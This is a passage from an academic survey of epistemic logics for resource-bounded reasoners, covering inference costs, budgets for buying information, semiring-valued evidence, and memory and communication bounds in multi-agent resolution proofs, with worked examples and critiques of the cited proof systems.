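The axiom also implies that an agent who explicitly believes one piece of her background knowledge explicitly believes all of it. Suppose that Kφ, Bφ and Kψ are true. Then φ and ψ are both true at every world she cannot rule out, so K(φ ↔ ψ) is true and Bψ follows. For example, if she called to mind that restaurants have waiters, she would also call to mind every theorem of logic and everything she knows about smoke. Balbiani and colleagues mention the special case in which perceiving a tautology makes an agent believe every valid sentence. The inferences they model usually avoid the problem because the agent uses the conditional φ → ψ without bringing it into working memory. But storing a belief, as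 they sketch it, would make that belief background knowledge while it was still in working memory, so the agent would explicitly believe the rest of her background knowledge too.

Contradictory perceptions also cause problems. If a faulty sensor makes Anne perceive red and then green, conjoining the two gives her the empty set, because no world in her model makes both true. She then believes every sentence that her background knowledge excludes, including p ∧ ¬p.

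The number of operations also doesn't measure the length of a proof. If ψ follows from φ, K(φ → ψ) is true, so a single ⊢(φ, ψ) is enough however long the proof is. Balbiani and colleagues justify the omniscience of K by treating background knowledge as a deductively closed knowledge base. This is reasonable for the code that the robots share, but a mathematician can hardly retrieve from memory an implication that nobody has yet proved.

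### Sharing the cost of an inference

Stefania Costantini, Andrea Formisano and Valentina Pitoni extended this approach to memory. They first attached time intervals to beliefs and inferences. *A Logic of Inferable in Multi-Agent Systems with Budget and Costs* (Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni 2021) then added costs. Its logic, L-DINF, keeps conjoining and inference from background knowledge, and adds inference from a conditional in working memory. For each agent, a model specifies which operations she can perform, what each costs in a single resource, and how much of that resource she has. The paper calls this amount a budget, but agents use it to make inferences, so it is a capacity in the sense used here.

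A group G can perform an operation α if at least one member is able to perform it and every member has enough resources for an equal share of the cost. The member who can perform it at the lowest cost does so, and if the inference succeeds, every member acquires the new belief. The formula [G:α]φ means that φ is true after α. If the group lacks the resources, nobody's beliefs change. This handles exhaustion better than Solaki's effortful announcements, under which even "she still does not know" is false when the agent cannot process what she hears.

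In their example, four smart homes with solar panels have capacities of 10, 7, 8 and 20. The first home believes that the temperature is high (t), and its background knowledge includes t → a, where a means that it switches on the air conditioning. A home that infers an action sentence such as a carries out the action. Inferring a from t has a cost of 20, which exceeds the first home's capacity. Split equally among the four homes, the cost is 5 each, which is within even the second home's capacity. All four homes then add the set of worlds where a is true to their explicit beliefs, and each home's capacity falls by 5. The homes then try three more operations.

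| Operation | Cost | Share | Capacities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group infers that the air conditioning goes on | 20 | 5 | 5, 2, 3, 15 |
| The group tries to infer that the washing machine goes on | 12 | 3 | 5, 2, 3, 15 |
| The third home, alone, conjoins "it is night" and "someone fears thieves" | 1 | 1 | 5, 2, 2, 15 |
| The group infers that the shutter closes | 8 | 2 | 3, 0, 0, 13 |

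The washing machine stays off because the second home has only 2 units and its share is 3, although the homes have 25 units in total. Under proportional sharing, the first inference would have left them with about 6, 4, 4 and 11 units, enough for the washing machine as well.

This failed inference reveals a mistake in the proof system. According to Costantini and colleagues, it is valid that a group member who believes φ and has φ → ψ as background knowledge will believe ψ after the group infers it. The second home believes that its clothes are dirty and knows the rule for the washing machine, but it cannot pay for the inference, so it does not come to believe the conclusion. The reduction axiom for this kind of inference also omits the ability to pay. The completeness proof uses that axiom to translate formulas with inferences into formulas without them, so the proof does not work as it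 stands.

We also cannot repair the axiom by adding the missing condition, because the language has no formulas about costs or capacities. Costantini and colleagues left them out to keep the logic computationally manageable. A formula can express that some member of the group is able to perform an operation, but not that the group has enough capacity to cover its cost. Solaki's inequalities between capacity and cost would express this condition. So would the inequalities in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024), where agents reason perfectly but spend resources to get information.

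The costs also conflict with representing beliefs as sets of worlds. If an agent lacks the resources to infer ψ, she can infer a less costly sentence that her background knowledge makes equivalent to ψ, and she then believes ψ too. Giving equivalent sentences the same cost would prevent this, but then the cost of an inference could not depend on how its conclusion is written.

Later work extends the logic's treatment of how groups act. *Modelling Agents Roles in the Epistemic Logic L-DINF* (Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni, 2022) adds roles within a group, and another paper by the same three takes account of each agent's preferences. Costantini, Formisano and Pitoni (2022) also use the logic to verify joint plans, with a syntax meant to help produce explanations for people. None of these additions makes the agents' beliefs more finely grained.

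### Do lists explain what an agent fails to know?

Returning to lists of sentences allows finer distinctions, but it again faces the objection of Fagin, Halpern and their co-authors that a list represents knowledge without modelling it. Velázquez Quesada accepts that lists can be too fine, since they distinguish p from p ∧ p and it is hard to imagine a situation in which the difference matters. Philosophers have long looked for something between sentences and sets of worlds, but David Lewis doubted there was a single natural way to find it. Velázquez Quesada therefore uses worlds for implicit information and lists for explicit information.

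The objection is strongest against a list that describes an agent at a single moment. In Velázquez Quesada's logic, an agent's initial list, rules and actions determine every later list. If we claim that the muddy child starts with ¬q → ¬p and p and has only her two rules, our claim implies that she needs two inferences to reach q. This explains how she comes to know q, and the explanation could turn out to be wrong. The logic doesn't explain her initial list or her rules.

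Emiliano Lorini, who co-developed DLEK, answers the objection in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) by making the worlds depend on the list. Each state includes a belief base for each agent, which is the set of sentences she has stored. The states she considers possible are those in which every sentence in her base is true. She explicitly believes what is in the base and implicitly believes what is true at all those states. If the muddy child has stored p and p → q but not q, then q is true at every state she considers possible, so she believes it implicitly but not yet explicitly.

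Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute awareness from the belief base too. William III is unaware of nuclear war because none of his stored beliefs mention it. The belief base thus determines both the worlds an agent considers possible and the sentences she is aware of, which Fagin and Halpern let the modeller choose independently. Lorini also shows how to translate his 2018 logic into Fagin and Halpern's, so the belief base adds an explanation but no expressive power. It does not explain why the child has stored p and p → q but not q. For that we need the history of what she has perceived and inferred, so Lorini's answer has to be combined with Velázquez Quesada's.

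The objection also applies to impossible worlds, since the modeller writes each of them as a list. But unlike a list of accepted sentences, they can represent a scenario that an agent considers until she infers that it is impossible. Before Alice applied modus tollens to her second card, she considered a scenario in which it had a vowel, and her inference eliminated that scenario. In Velázquez Quesada's logic, the card already has a consonant in every world she considers. Before the inference, her list lacks the sentence that the card has no vowel, but it would also lack that sentence if she had never thought about the card.

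## Charging for information instead of inference

The agents in the last few sections have to work for their conclusions, but apart from Solaki's effortful announcements, their information is free. Other logics idealise inference instead. Their agents see every consequence of what they know at once, but have to pay to find anything out. This fits many real situations. The result of a blood test or an archive search, for example, is often easy to interpret but expensive to get.

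### What a given sum can buy

Naumov and Tao (2015), in *Budget-Constrained Knowledge in Multiagent Systems*, start with a privacy example. Under the European "right to be forgotten", search engines must remove links to certain newspaper articles, but libraries keep the newspapers. Anyone can still find the information, but only by spending a lot of time or money. To state such facts precisely, they attach a budget to the knowledge operator. We write K<sup>c</sup>φ, instead of their box, for "the agent can learn φ by spending at most c".

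Their example uses the fees that seven US states charge for a criminal background check. Maryland charges 18 dollars and Florida 24. Suppose John has criminal records only in these two states. Then 18 dollars is enough to learn that he has a record, and 42 dollars is the minimum needed to learn that he has two.

In the formal model, each agent has a set of justifications, such as the result of a check in Florida. Every justification has a price, and a relation that links two worlds if the justification does not tell them apart. The clause is

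M, w ⊨ K<sup>c</sup>φ if and only if there is a finite set J of justifications with a total price of at most c, such that φ is true at every world that no member of J tells apart from w

This requires only that some affordable set would answer the question. Someone with 18 dollars might spend 15 in Iowa and learn only that John has no record there. Like Bjerring and Skipper's count of steps, the budget includes only the successful search, not the failed ones.

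The axioms are

- K<sup>c</sup>φ → φ
- K<sup>c</sup>φ → K<sup>c</sup>K<sup>c</sup>φ
- K<sup>c</sup>(φ → ψ) → (K<sup>d</sup>φ → K<sup>c+d</sup>ψ)

together with a rule that if φ is provable, so is K<sup>c</sup>φ for every c, including zero. The third axiom resembles Bjerring and Skipper's theorem, in which steps also add up. But their agent needs a further step for modus ponens, and here modus ponens adds nothing to the price. Whatever the agent can learn for nothing is therefore closed under logical consequence.

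With a positive budget, closure can seem to fail. For 24 dollars an agent can learn that John has a record in Florida, and for the same price she can learn that he has one in Maryland, but she can't learn the conjunction for 24 dollars. This is because she can't afford both checks, not because she fails to make an inference.

Agents in S5 know what they do not know, but the corresponding principle for budgets, ¬K<sup>c</sup>φ → K<sup>c</sup>¬K<sup>c</sup>φ, is not valid. Suppose Frank has no record in any of the seven states. Then nobody can learn for 100 dollars that he has one, because it is false. But 100 dollars is too little to establish that nobody can learn this, because any unchecked state might hold a record that a single check would reveal, and checking all seven states costs 144 dollars.

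The principle fails even when information is free. In a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where opening a door costs nothing, a visitor cannot learn that there is a vacancy, since there is none. To learn that she cannot learn this, she would have to open every door, but the definition allows her only finitely many justifications. If we let her use countably many, the principle becomes valid for a budget of zero, but it still fails if opening each door costs one lira.

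Naumov and Tao prove that their axioms are complete. But their operator describes only what an agent could buy, and the model includes no actual purchases. No formula expresses that an agent who starts with 24 dollars and pays for the Maryland check has 6 left, too little for Florida. In *Information Flow under Budget Constraints* (2017), Naumov and Tao later studied when some pieces of information determine others within a given budget.

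### Asking a question and paying for the answer

Dolgorukov and Gladyshev (2023), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Budget-Constrained Agents*, model buying information as an action. Their agents pay to ask whether a sentence is true and receive a correct answer. The question is public, but only the agent who asked learns the answer. For example, a bystander who sees a patient take a medical test that costs 20 learns that the patient had at least 20 and now knows the result, but does not learn the result. Dolgorukov and colleagues let groups share the cost of a question and call such questions semi-public queries.

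A model has possible worlds and, for each agent i, a relation with the properties required by S5. Each world also determines two kinds of number, neither of which can be negative:

- c<sub>i</sub>(A), the cost to agent i of asking whether A is true, for every propositional sentence A
- b<sub>i</sub>, agent i's budget.

Costs and budgets may vary from world to world, so an agent may be unsure of a cost or even of her own budget.

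When a group G asks whether A is true, the member with the lowest cost does the asking and everyone pays an equal share, as the smart homes did for their inferences. Let c be that lowest cost and |G| the number of members. The group can afford the query if every member can pay her share:

Afford(G, A) is true if and only if b<sub>i</sub> ≥ c/|G| for every i in G

The query then changes the model in three ways.

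1. It deletes the worlds where G cannot afford the query, because everyone sees G pay.
2. For each member of G, it removes the links between worlds that disagree about A. Everyone else keeps the links between the remaining worlds.
3. It subtracts c/|G| from each member's budget.

Unlike a public announcement, a query cannot delete the worlds where the answer is false, because outsiders do not hear the answer and still consider those worlds possible.

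The formula [A?<sub>G</sub>]φ means that φ is true after G asks whether A is true:

M, w ⊨ [A?<sub>G</sub>]φ if and only if either Afford(G, A) is false at w, or M<sup>A?G</sup>, w ⊨ φ

where M<sup>A?G</sup> is the changed model. If the group cannot afford the query, [A?<sub>G</sub>]φ is true for every φ, the opposite of what happens with effortful announcements.

The most important reduction axiom concerns what a member i of the group will know:

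[A?<sub>G</sub>]K<sub>i</sub>φ ↔ (Afford(G, A) → ((A → K<sub>i</sub>(A → [A?<sub>G</sub>]φ)) ∧ (¬A → K<sub>i</sub>(¬A → [A?<sub>G</sub>]φ))))

Suppose that G can afford the query and A is true. By the axiom, i will know φ afterwards if and only if she already knows that, if A is true, φ will hold after the query. If A is false, the same applies with ¬A in place of A. For an agent j outside the group, the axiom is simpler:

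[A?<sub>G</sub>]K<sub>j</sub>φ ↔ (Afford(G, A) → K<sub>j</sub>[A?<sub>G</sub>]φ)

This has the same form as the axiom for public announcements, with Afford(G, A) as the sentence announced.

For example, let A and φ both be the atomic sentence p, and let p be true. By the first axiom, i will know p if and only if she now knows p → (Afford(G, p) → p). She knows this formula because it is a tautology and she reasons perfectly, so she will know p.

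### Three countries and a telescope

In the main example of Dolgorukov and colleagues, three countries n, m and l want to know whether a claim p about the universe is true. They could find out by building a telescope, which would cost 30 in n, 20 in m and 30 in l. Their budgets are 15, 10 and 5.

| Who asks | Lowest cost | Share | Can every member pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n alone | 30 | 30 | no, n has 15 |
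| m alone | 20 | 20 | no, m has 10 |
| l alone | 30 | 30 | no, l has 5 |
| n and m | 20 | 10 | yes |
| n and l | 30 | 15 | no, l has 5 |
| m and l | 20 | 10 | no, l has 5 |
| all three | 20 | 6⅔ | no, l has 5 |

The three countries have 30 in total, more than enough for a telescope in m, but l cannot pay a third of the cost. Only n and m together can build it, by paying 10 each. Dolgorukov and colleagues note that the logic's inequalities can express other ways of dividing the cost besides equal shares.

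The countries know all the costs and budgets, except that l is unsure whether m's budget is 10 or 9. The model therefore has four worlds, one for each combination of p's truth value and m's budget. In the actual world, p is true and m's budget is 10. At first, n and m cannot tell this world from the one where p is false and m's budget is 10, and l cannot tell any of the four apart.

When n and m build the telescope, the two worlds where m has only 9 disappear, because m could not have paid its share there. For n and m, the link between the two remaining worlds also disappears, so both know that p is true. This is common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Afterwards, n has 5 left and m has 0.

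The third country, l, still considers both remaining worlds possible, so it does not know whether p is true. But at both worlds n and m know whether p is true, so l knows that they know. It also learns that m had at least 10, which resolves its uncertainty about m's budget.

### Why some questions have to be free

Dolgorukov and colleagues impose two conditions on costs. Asking about a tautology costs nothing, and asking whether A costs the same as asking whether B if A is logically equivalent to B or to ¬B. These conditions make sense for perfect reasoners. A question divides the worlds into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. Equivalent formulas divide them in the same way, and negating a formula only swaps the two sides. A tautology is true at every world, so the answer excludes none of them and the question costs nothing.

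Ordinary reasoners would pay for some of these answers. For example, an adversary trying to factor N, a product of two large primes, would gladly pay to learn the second-last binary digit of the smaller factor. We can write one propositional sentence stating that if two binary numbers greater than 1 multiply to N, the second-last digit of the smaller is 1, and another stating that this digit is 0. One of the two sentences is a tautology, so asking about it is free.

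The conditions on costs presuppose that agents are logically omniscient, but the agents would still be omniscient without them. If a query about a tautology cost 5, an agent would spend 5 on an answer she already had.

Beyond these two conditions, the costs of related questions are independent. Suppose that asking about p costs 30, while asking about p ∧ q and asking about p ∧ ¬q cost 1 each. An agent can then find out whether p is true for 2 by asking the last two questions, because p is true if either answer is yes and false if both are no. Dolgorukov and Gladyshev mention a further condition that could be added, that a compound question should cost no more than its parts together. Asking about p would then cost at most 2, because p is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). Naumov and Tao don't need such a condition, because K<sup>c</sup>φ is true whenever some set of justifications within the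 budget c establishes φ.

### What can be proved and computed

Dolgorukov and colleagues prove that their logic is sound and complete. In the language without common knowledge, the reduction axioms can eliminate queries from any formula. Common knowledge prevents a full translation, so the proof system has an additional rule for what a group will commonly know after a query. Completeness holds for single formulas but not for infinite sets of assumptions. For instance, an infinite set of formulas that together require a question to cost more than every natural number has no model, although every finite subset does.

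Model checking means determining whether a formula is true in a finite model. Dolgorukov and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the model. Queries never add worlds or links, so the algorithm can work on the original model and record which parts remain after each sequence of queries. Their definition of a finite model needs a small repair, because it allows only finitely many sentences to have a positive cost. If p costs 30, so do p ∧ p, p ∧ p ∧ p and infinitely many other equivalent sentences, so even the telescope model is not finite in this sense. Listing only the costs of the questions that occur in the formula would fix this.

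Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some model, is harder. This problem is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. It also belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time. Common knowledge makes the problem EXPTIME-hard even without costs or queries. To prove that the problem is in NEXPTIME, Dolgorukov and colleagues show that every satisfiable formula is true in a model with at most exponentially many worlds. Costs and budgets can take infinitely many values, but only the truth of the inequalities in the formula matters, so a computer can guess which are true and then solve them for suitable numbers. The problem's exact complexity is still open.

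### Resources that are not amounts of money

Both logics add costs, which is right for money but not for every resource. Naumov and Tao point out that two people who investigate at the same time need only the longer of their times. Some resources, such as a security clearance, are not numbers. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents resources by a semiring, an algebraic structure with two operations. The choice a ⊕ b means "a or b", and the combination a ⊙ b means "a together with b".

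| Resource | a ⊕ b | a ⊙ b | Using nothing | Strongest resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a robot exploring a graph | smaller amount | sum | 0 | ∞ |
| Time spent watching one device | smaller amount | larger amount | 0 | ∞ |
| Roles that give access to databases | union | intersection | all roles | no roles |

In the last row, a qualification is a set of roles, and a user meets it by having any one of them, so a larger set is easier to meet. A semiring's operations must obey familiar laws, such as that a ⊙ (b ⊕ c) equals (a ⊙ b) ⊕ (a ⊙ c) and that combining a with nothing gives a.

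A piece of evidence is the set of worlds it does not rule out. The possible pieces of evidence form a topology, a collection of sets that includes the set X of all worlds and the empty set, and is closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions. Its members are called open sets, and intersecting two of them combines two pieces of evidence. For each world x and open set U, the model specifies which resources suffice to obtain U at x, subject to the following conditions.

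- If a is sufficient for U, so is a together with anything else.
- If a is sufficient for U, it is sufficient for any weaker evidence, that is, any open set that contains U.
- If a and b are each sufficient for U, so is a ⊕ b.
- If a is sufficient for U and b for V, then a ⊙ b is sufficient for U ∩ V.
- The strongest resource is sufficient for X.

The operator F<sub>a</sub> expresses that evidence is available for a:

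M, x ⊨ F<sub>a</sub>φ if and only if a is sufficient at x for some open set U, and φ is true at every world in U

The world x need not belong to U, so the evidence may be misleading. Majer and colleagues add a second operator to express that truthful evidence for φ is available for a. This operator requires φ to be true throughout some open set that contains x.

### Watching a stream of digits

The simplest example is a device that outputs a stream of 0s and 1s, one digit per unit of time. An observer who has seen 001 has evidence that leaves open every stream beginning with 001. Time n is sufficient for a piece of evidence if some observation of at most n digits establishes it.

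Suppose the stream is 00101010… and continues to alternate. The observer needs three units of time to learn that it contains a 1, so F<sub>3</sub> is true of this sentence and F<sub>2</sub> is not. She also needs three to learn that the third digit is 1, and five to learn that the fifth is 1. She can learn both digits in five units, not eight, because the longer observation includes the shorter one. This is why the table combines times by taking the larger one.

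The stream also never contains two 1s in a row, but no finite observation can establish this, because 11 could still come next. She is in the same position as the visitor to the full hotel.

The example violates the condition on combinations when Majer and colleagues also allow mistaken observations. Suppose that the observer of a stream beginning with 0 may misread the first digit as 1. One unit of time is then enough for evidence that the digit is 0 and for evidence that it is 1. By the condition, one unit must also be enough for the intersection of these two sets of streams, which is empty. But every observation is compatible with some streams, so none gives evidence for the empty set. We could stipulate that one unit is enough for the empty set, but every sentence is trivially true throughout that set, so the observer would have evidence for everything. The robot Anne had the same problem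 when her sensor reported both red and green. Without misreadings, the example satisfies all the conditions.

Evidence alone does not justify a belief, because other evidence may contradict it. Majer and colleagues therefore use two budgets, one for finding support and one for finding objections. A belief in φ is justified on budgets a and b if a is enough to obtain evidence for φ that is compatible with every consistent piece of evidence obtainable with b. When both budgets are small, the justification is superficial, because the evidence has been tested only against objections obtainable on a small budget. They suggest this may help describe how unsubstantiated claims spread on social networks. In the energy example, raising the first budget can only add justified beliefs, while raising the second can only remove them.

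Majer and colleagues prove completeness for their basic logic and several extensions, but leave decidability open. Poiger, Sedlár and colleagues (2026) announced decidability results for the basic logic and extensions of it in a July talk, also called *Knowledge on a Budget*.

### Can a tautology have a price?

Naumov and Tao's rule gives every theorem zero cost, and Dolgorukov and colleagues stipulate the same for tautologies. Majer and colleagues make zero cost optional. They require only that some resource be sufficient for X, the evidence that leaves every world open, because a hard mathematical proof may take substantial resources. This seems to bring the cost of inference back into a logic of evidence.

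F<sub>a</sub> doesn't measure the resources that inference takes, because it is closed under provable consequence. If φ → ψ is provable, so is F<sub>a</sub>φ → F<sub>a</sub>ψ. Any two tautologies provably imply each other, so the same resources are sufficient for both, even if one is p ∨ ¬p and the other states a digit of N's smaller factor.

Requiring resources for tautologies also restricts all other evidence. X is the weakest possible evidence, so any resource that is sufficient for some evidence is sufficient for X. Suppose that resources are amounts of money and we charge 100 for X because some theorem is hard to prove. Then no evidence is available for less than 100, even evidence that a light is on. Once an agent has paid 100, she has evidence for every theorem at no extra charge, so the price of a theorem doesn't depend on the length of its proof.

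Drawing inferences from evidence also requires no additional resources. If a is enough to obtain evidence for φ, and b is enough to obtain evidence for φ → ψ, then a ⊙ b is enough to obtain evidence for ψ, with nothing added for modus ponens. For the observer of the stream, combining n with n gives n again, so the set of propositions she can establish in n units of time is closed under logical consequence.

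Majer and colleagues attach resources to sets of worlds, which is an obstacle to assigning costs to proofs because every tautology is true at the same set. The costs would have to attach to something that can differ between two proofs, such as the terms of justification logic. This logic replaces the knowledge operator with formulas of the form t:φ, where the term t encodes the agent's evidence for φ. *Semirings of Evidence* (Baur and Studer 2023) interprets these terms in a semiring, which can represent the cost of obtaining knowledge. Since the cost belongs to the term, an easy proof and a hard proof of the same sentence can have different costs.

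## Several bounded reasoners

An agent who lacks a conclusion can derive it or obtain it from an outside source. If there are other agents, she can also get it from one who has already derived it, so messages can replace inferences. Messages can also replace memory, because another agent can store a result until she needs it. But the other agents are bounded reasoners too, so she may be wrong about what they believe if she assumes they have drawn every conclusion they could.

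### Time, memory and messages

Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), in *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, add limits on memory and messages to the kind of timed reasoning that Timed Reasoning Logics describe. Each agent has a permanent store of premises and a small working memory, and she can reason only with the sentences in working memory. In each cycle she does one of four things:

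- reads one of her premises into working memory
- infers a sentence from those in working memory
- copies a sentence from another agent's working memory
- does nothing.

A new sentence may overwrite an old one, and must do so if the agent's memory is full. A derivation's time is measured by the number of cycles, its memory by the largest number of sentences an agent holds at once, and its communication by the number of copies.

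Even a single agent can trade one of these resources for another. In one example, she needs the same intermediate result early in a proof and again at the end. She finishes the proof in 14 operations if her memory can hold four sentences, but needs 17 if it can hold only three, because she has to overwrite the result and derive it again.

The main example uses clauses, which are disjunctions of atomic sentences and their negations. The agents' only rule is resolution, which takes a clause containing an atomic sentence and a clause containing its negation, and joins what remains of the two. From p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ q it gives q, and from q and ¬q it gives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The task is to derive a contradiction from p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. Each clause excludes one of the four combinations of truth values for p and q, so all four are needed.

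A single agent can derive q from the first two clauses, but she must then keep q in memory while she reads the other two and derives ¬q. She needs memory for three sentences and finishes in cycle 8, counting her empty starting memory as cycle 1. Two agents who each have all four premises can finish in cycle 6, with memory for only two sentences each.

| Cycle | Agent 1's working memory | Agent 2's working memory |
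|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | empty |
| 2 | p ∨ q | p ∨ ¬q |
| 3 | p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q | p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ ¬q |
| 4 | p ∨ q, q | p ∨ ¬q, ¬q |
| 5 | p ∨ q, q | q (copied), ¬q |
| 6 | p ∨ q, q | q, contradiction |

### Bounds as axioms

The logic for such systems, BMCL, combines beliefs with branching time. A model is a tree of states, and each branch is one possible course of events, depending on what the agents do. B<sub>i</sub>α means that clause α is in agent i's working memory, and EXφ means that φ is true in some possible next state. If we write ⊥ for the contradiction and EX⁵ for five uses of EX, then EX⁵B<sub>2</sub>⊥ is true at the start of the table, because cycle 6 is five moves away.

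The bounds are axioms of the logic. If agent i has room for n sentences, the axiom for memory is

(B<sub>i</sub>α<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ B<sub>i</sub>α<sub>n</sub>) → ¬B<sub>i</sub>α<sub>n+1</sub>

for any n + 1 different clauses. A further axiom limits the number of times she has copied a clause. To count earlier copies, the language needs operators for the past as well as the future. The remaining axioms describe what the agents can do. For example, if j has α in working memory and i can still copy, then there is a next state in which i has α too and has made one more copy. Alechina and colleagues prove that the logic is sound, and complete for single formulas.

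They use the model checker Mocha to find the bounds for particular problems, instead of deriving them by hand. Two strings of bits represent each cell of an agent's memory, one for the unnegated atomic sentences in a clause and one for the negated ones. If the atomic sentences are p, q and r, then p ∨ ¬r becomes 100 and 001. Resolution is then a simple operation on bits. A counter for each agent records how often she has copied, and disables copying when she reaches her limit.

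To find a derivation, they use Mocha to check the claim that the agents never reach the contradiction. If the agents can reach it, Mocha returns a counterexample, which is a derivation. The journal version by Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009) uses the same model checker with a logic called BMCL-CTL.

### What a second reasoner saves

The table below gives the results for the four clauses. When two agents divide the premises, one has p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, and the other has ¬p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q.

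| Who has which premises | Memory | Copies | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has all four | 3 | none | 8 |
| Two agents have all four each | 2 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 6 |
| Two agents have all four each | 3 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 6 |
| Two agents have all four each | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 8 |
| Two agents have all four each | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 |
| Two agents have two each | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 7 |
| Two agents have two each | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 7 |
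| Two agents have two each | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 8 |

Adding a second agent cuts the time from eight cycles to six. This does not halve the time, because one agent has to combine both results at the end. Extra memory does not make the pair faster, but it lets them work without messages, since either agent can then solve the problem alone. If each agent can hold only two sentences and they cannot exchange messages, they cannot solve the problem.

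If one of the two agents has room for only one sentence, she cannot apply resolution, which needs two. She can still help by storing q while the other agent derives ¬q. The other agent then copies q back, and the pair take nine cycles, one more than a single agent with the same total memory.

In the last row, Alechina and colleagues give one copy instead of two. This must be a slip, because the agent with one cell can't make any inferences, so the other agent needs all four clauses and has to copy the two she lacks.

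How the agents divide the premises also matters. If one had the two clauses containing q and the other the two containing ¬q, they could follow the six-cycle derivation above with a single copy. Under the division in the table, neither can make a useful inference before copying something, because p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q resolve only to tautologies.

Three atomic sentences give eight clauses. A single agent needs room for four sentences and takes 16 cycles, while two agents, each with room for two sentences, take 13 cycles and exchange four messages.

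Like Bjerring and Skipper's count of steps, these figures describe the best derivation the agents could find. An agent may always do nothing, so the agents can reach the contradiction but never have to. The bounds are fixed parameters of the logic, so its formulas can't compare one allocation of memory with another.

Nguyen (2011), in *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Multi-agent Systems*, identifies two further drawbacks. Every state must record the agents' remaining resources, which increases the number of states. The temporal language describes the system as a whole, and cannot express what some of the agents could achieve without the others. Nguyen's later logics instead specify the resources each action uses, and their formulas can express that a particular group can reach a result with a given amount of resources.

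### Pooling what the members know

When two agents divide the four clauses between them, each agent's premises are consistent but the combined premises are not. In epistemic logic, what follows from a group's combined information is called distributed knowledge. A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D<sub>G</sub>φ, if φ is true at every world that no member of G can rule out. In standard models, distributed knowledge is closed under logical consequence, as individual knowledge is.

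A group can have distributed knowledge of something that its members cannot come to know by talking. Suppose that p is true and that b knows it but a does not. The pair then have distributed knowledge of "p, and a does not know p". Once b tells a that p is true, the sentence is false, so neither can know it. Thomas Ågotnes and Yì Wáng therefore proposed an explicit action of pooling, called resolution, after which each member can rule out every world that any member could rule out before. It is unrelated to the inference rule of the same name.

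Solaki uses pooling to explain how bounded groups turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that the members actually have, in a chapter of the thesis with a later journal version, *Actualizing distributed knowledge in bounded groups* (2023). The models contain impossible worlds, so pooling the premises does not automatically give anyone the conclusion. Pooling also has a cost c(G). If M<sup>G</sup> is the model after pooling, the clause is

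M, w ⊨ ⟨R<sub>G</sub>⟩φ if and only if every member of G has a capacity of at least c(G), and M<sup>G</sup>, w ⊨ φ

Each member of the group bears the full cost c(G), whereas the countries that built a telescope divided the cost of their query. Agents outside the group lose only the time that the members spend pooling. Similarly, agents who apply an inference rule bear its full cost, while the others lose time waiting and cannot tell whether their colleagues have made the inference.

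In a group version of Wason's selection task, agent a sees the card with A and agent b sees the card with 7. Both know the rule that every card with a vowel also has an even number. Both can apply modus ponens, but only agent a can apply modus tollens. The first resource is time and the second is memory.

| Action | a's capacity afterwards | b's capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 6) | (6, 4) |
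| They pool what they see, at (1, 1) each | (5, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Both apply modus ponens to the first card, at (1, 2) each | (4, 3) | (4, 1) |
| a applies modus tollens to the second card, at (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| They pool again, at (1, 1) each | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the third action, both know that the first card has an even number, but only a knows that the second has no vowel. Pooling again gives b this conclusion without her deriving it. The example follows dialogues recorded in experiments, where often only one member of a group works out that the 7 must be turned over and then tells the others. Solaki says that b's resources would not have let her find the solution alone. At the start, however, b has enough capacity to apply modus tollens but lacks the rule.

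The order of communication and inference can vary. In another example, two people see different shadows of a hidden object, one a circle and the other a square. Neither can identify the object alone, but after pooling their observations, both infer in two steps that it is a cylinder. They start with capacity (5, 5) and end with (0, 2), which leaves no time for another inference.

Solaki proves that if a group has distributed knowledge that φ will be true after pooling, then every member knows φ after pooling. The members need not know that the others know it, because reasoning about each other takes further effort. For perfect reasoners, pooling would usually lead to common knowledge.

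Pooling can still give bounded agents too much knowledge. In the card example, a and b both consider an impossible world that lists what each of them sees but none of the conclusions. This world survives pooling, but if the modeller had left it out, pooling would have removed every impossible world and made both agents omniscient, using (1, 1) in resources each. The resources required also depend on who is pooling and not on how much they share, so the same two people would use as much to exchange a single observation as to exchange everything they know. BMCL avoids this by counting messages sentence by sentence.

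### Crediting others with conclusions they have not reached

*Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2009) extends BMCL to agents who have to work out what others believe because they cannot ask each other everything. When Ann copies a clause from Bob, she now comes to believe that Bob believes it. If she believes that he believes two clauses that resolve to a third, she can also infer that he will believe the third in the next cycle. The extension adds a bound on how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested.

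Ann may attribute an inference to Bob that he does not make. Suppose his working memory is full and contains p, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ r. He can infer q or r in the next cycle, but not both. Ann simulates the first inference and concludes that he believes q, but he infers r and overwrites ¬p ∨ q. She is wrong about him, although q follows from what he believed and he has the rule needed to derive it. Waiting may not help, since he would have to read ¬p ∨ q again and may always do something else instead.

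Such a mistake can lead to false beliefs about other things. Suppose there are two children in the muddy children puzzle, and only b is muddy. She can see that a is clean, so the father's statement implies that she is the muddy one. But she has not yet made this inference when he asks whether she knows if she is muddy, and she says no. If a assumes that b has made the inference, a will conclude that she herself must be muddy. Each of a's inferences is valid, but her assumption about b is false.

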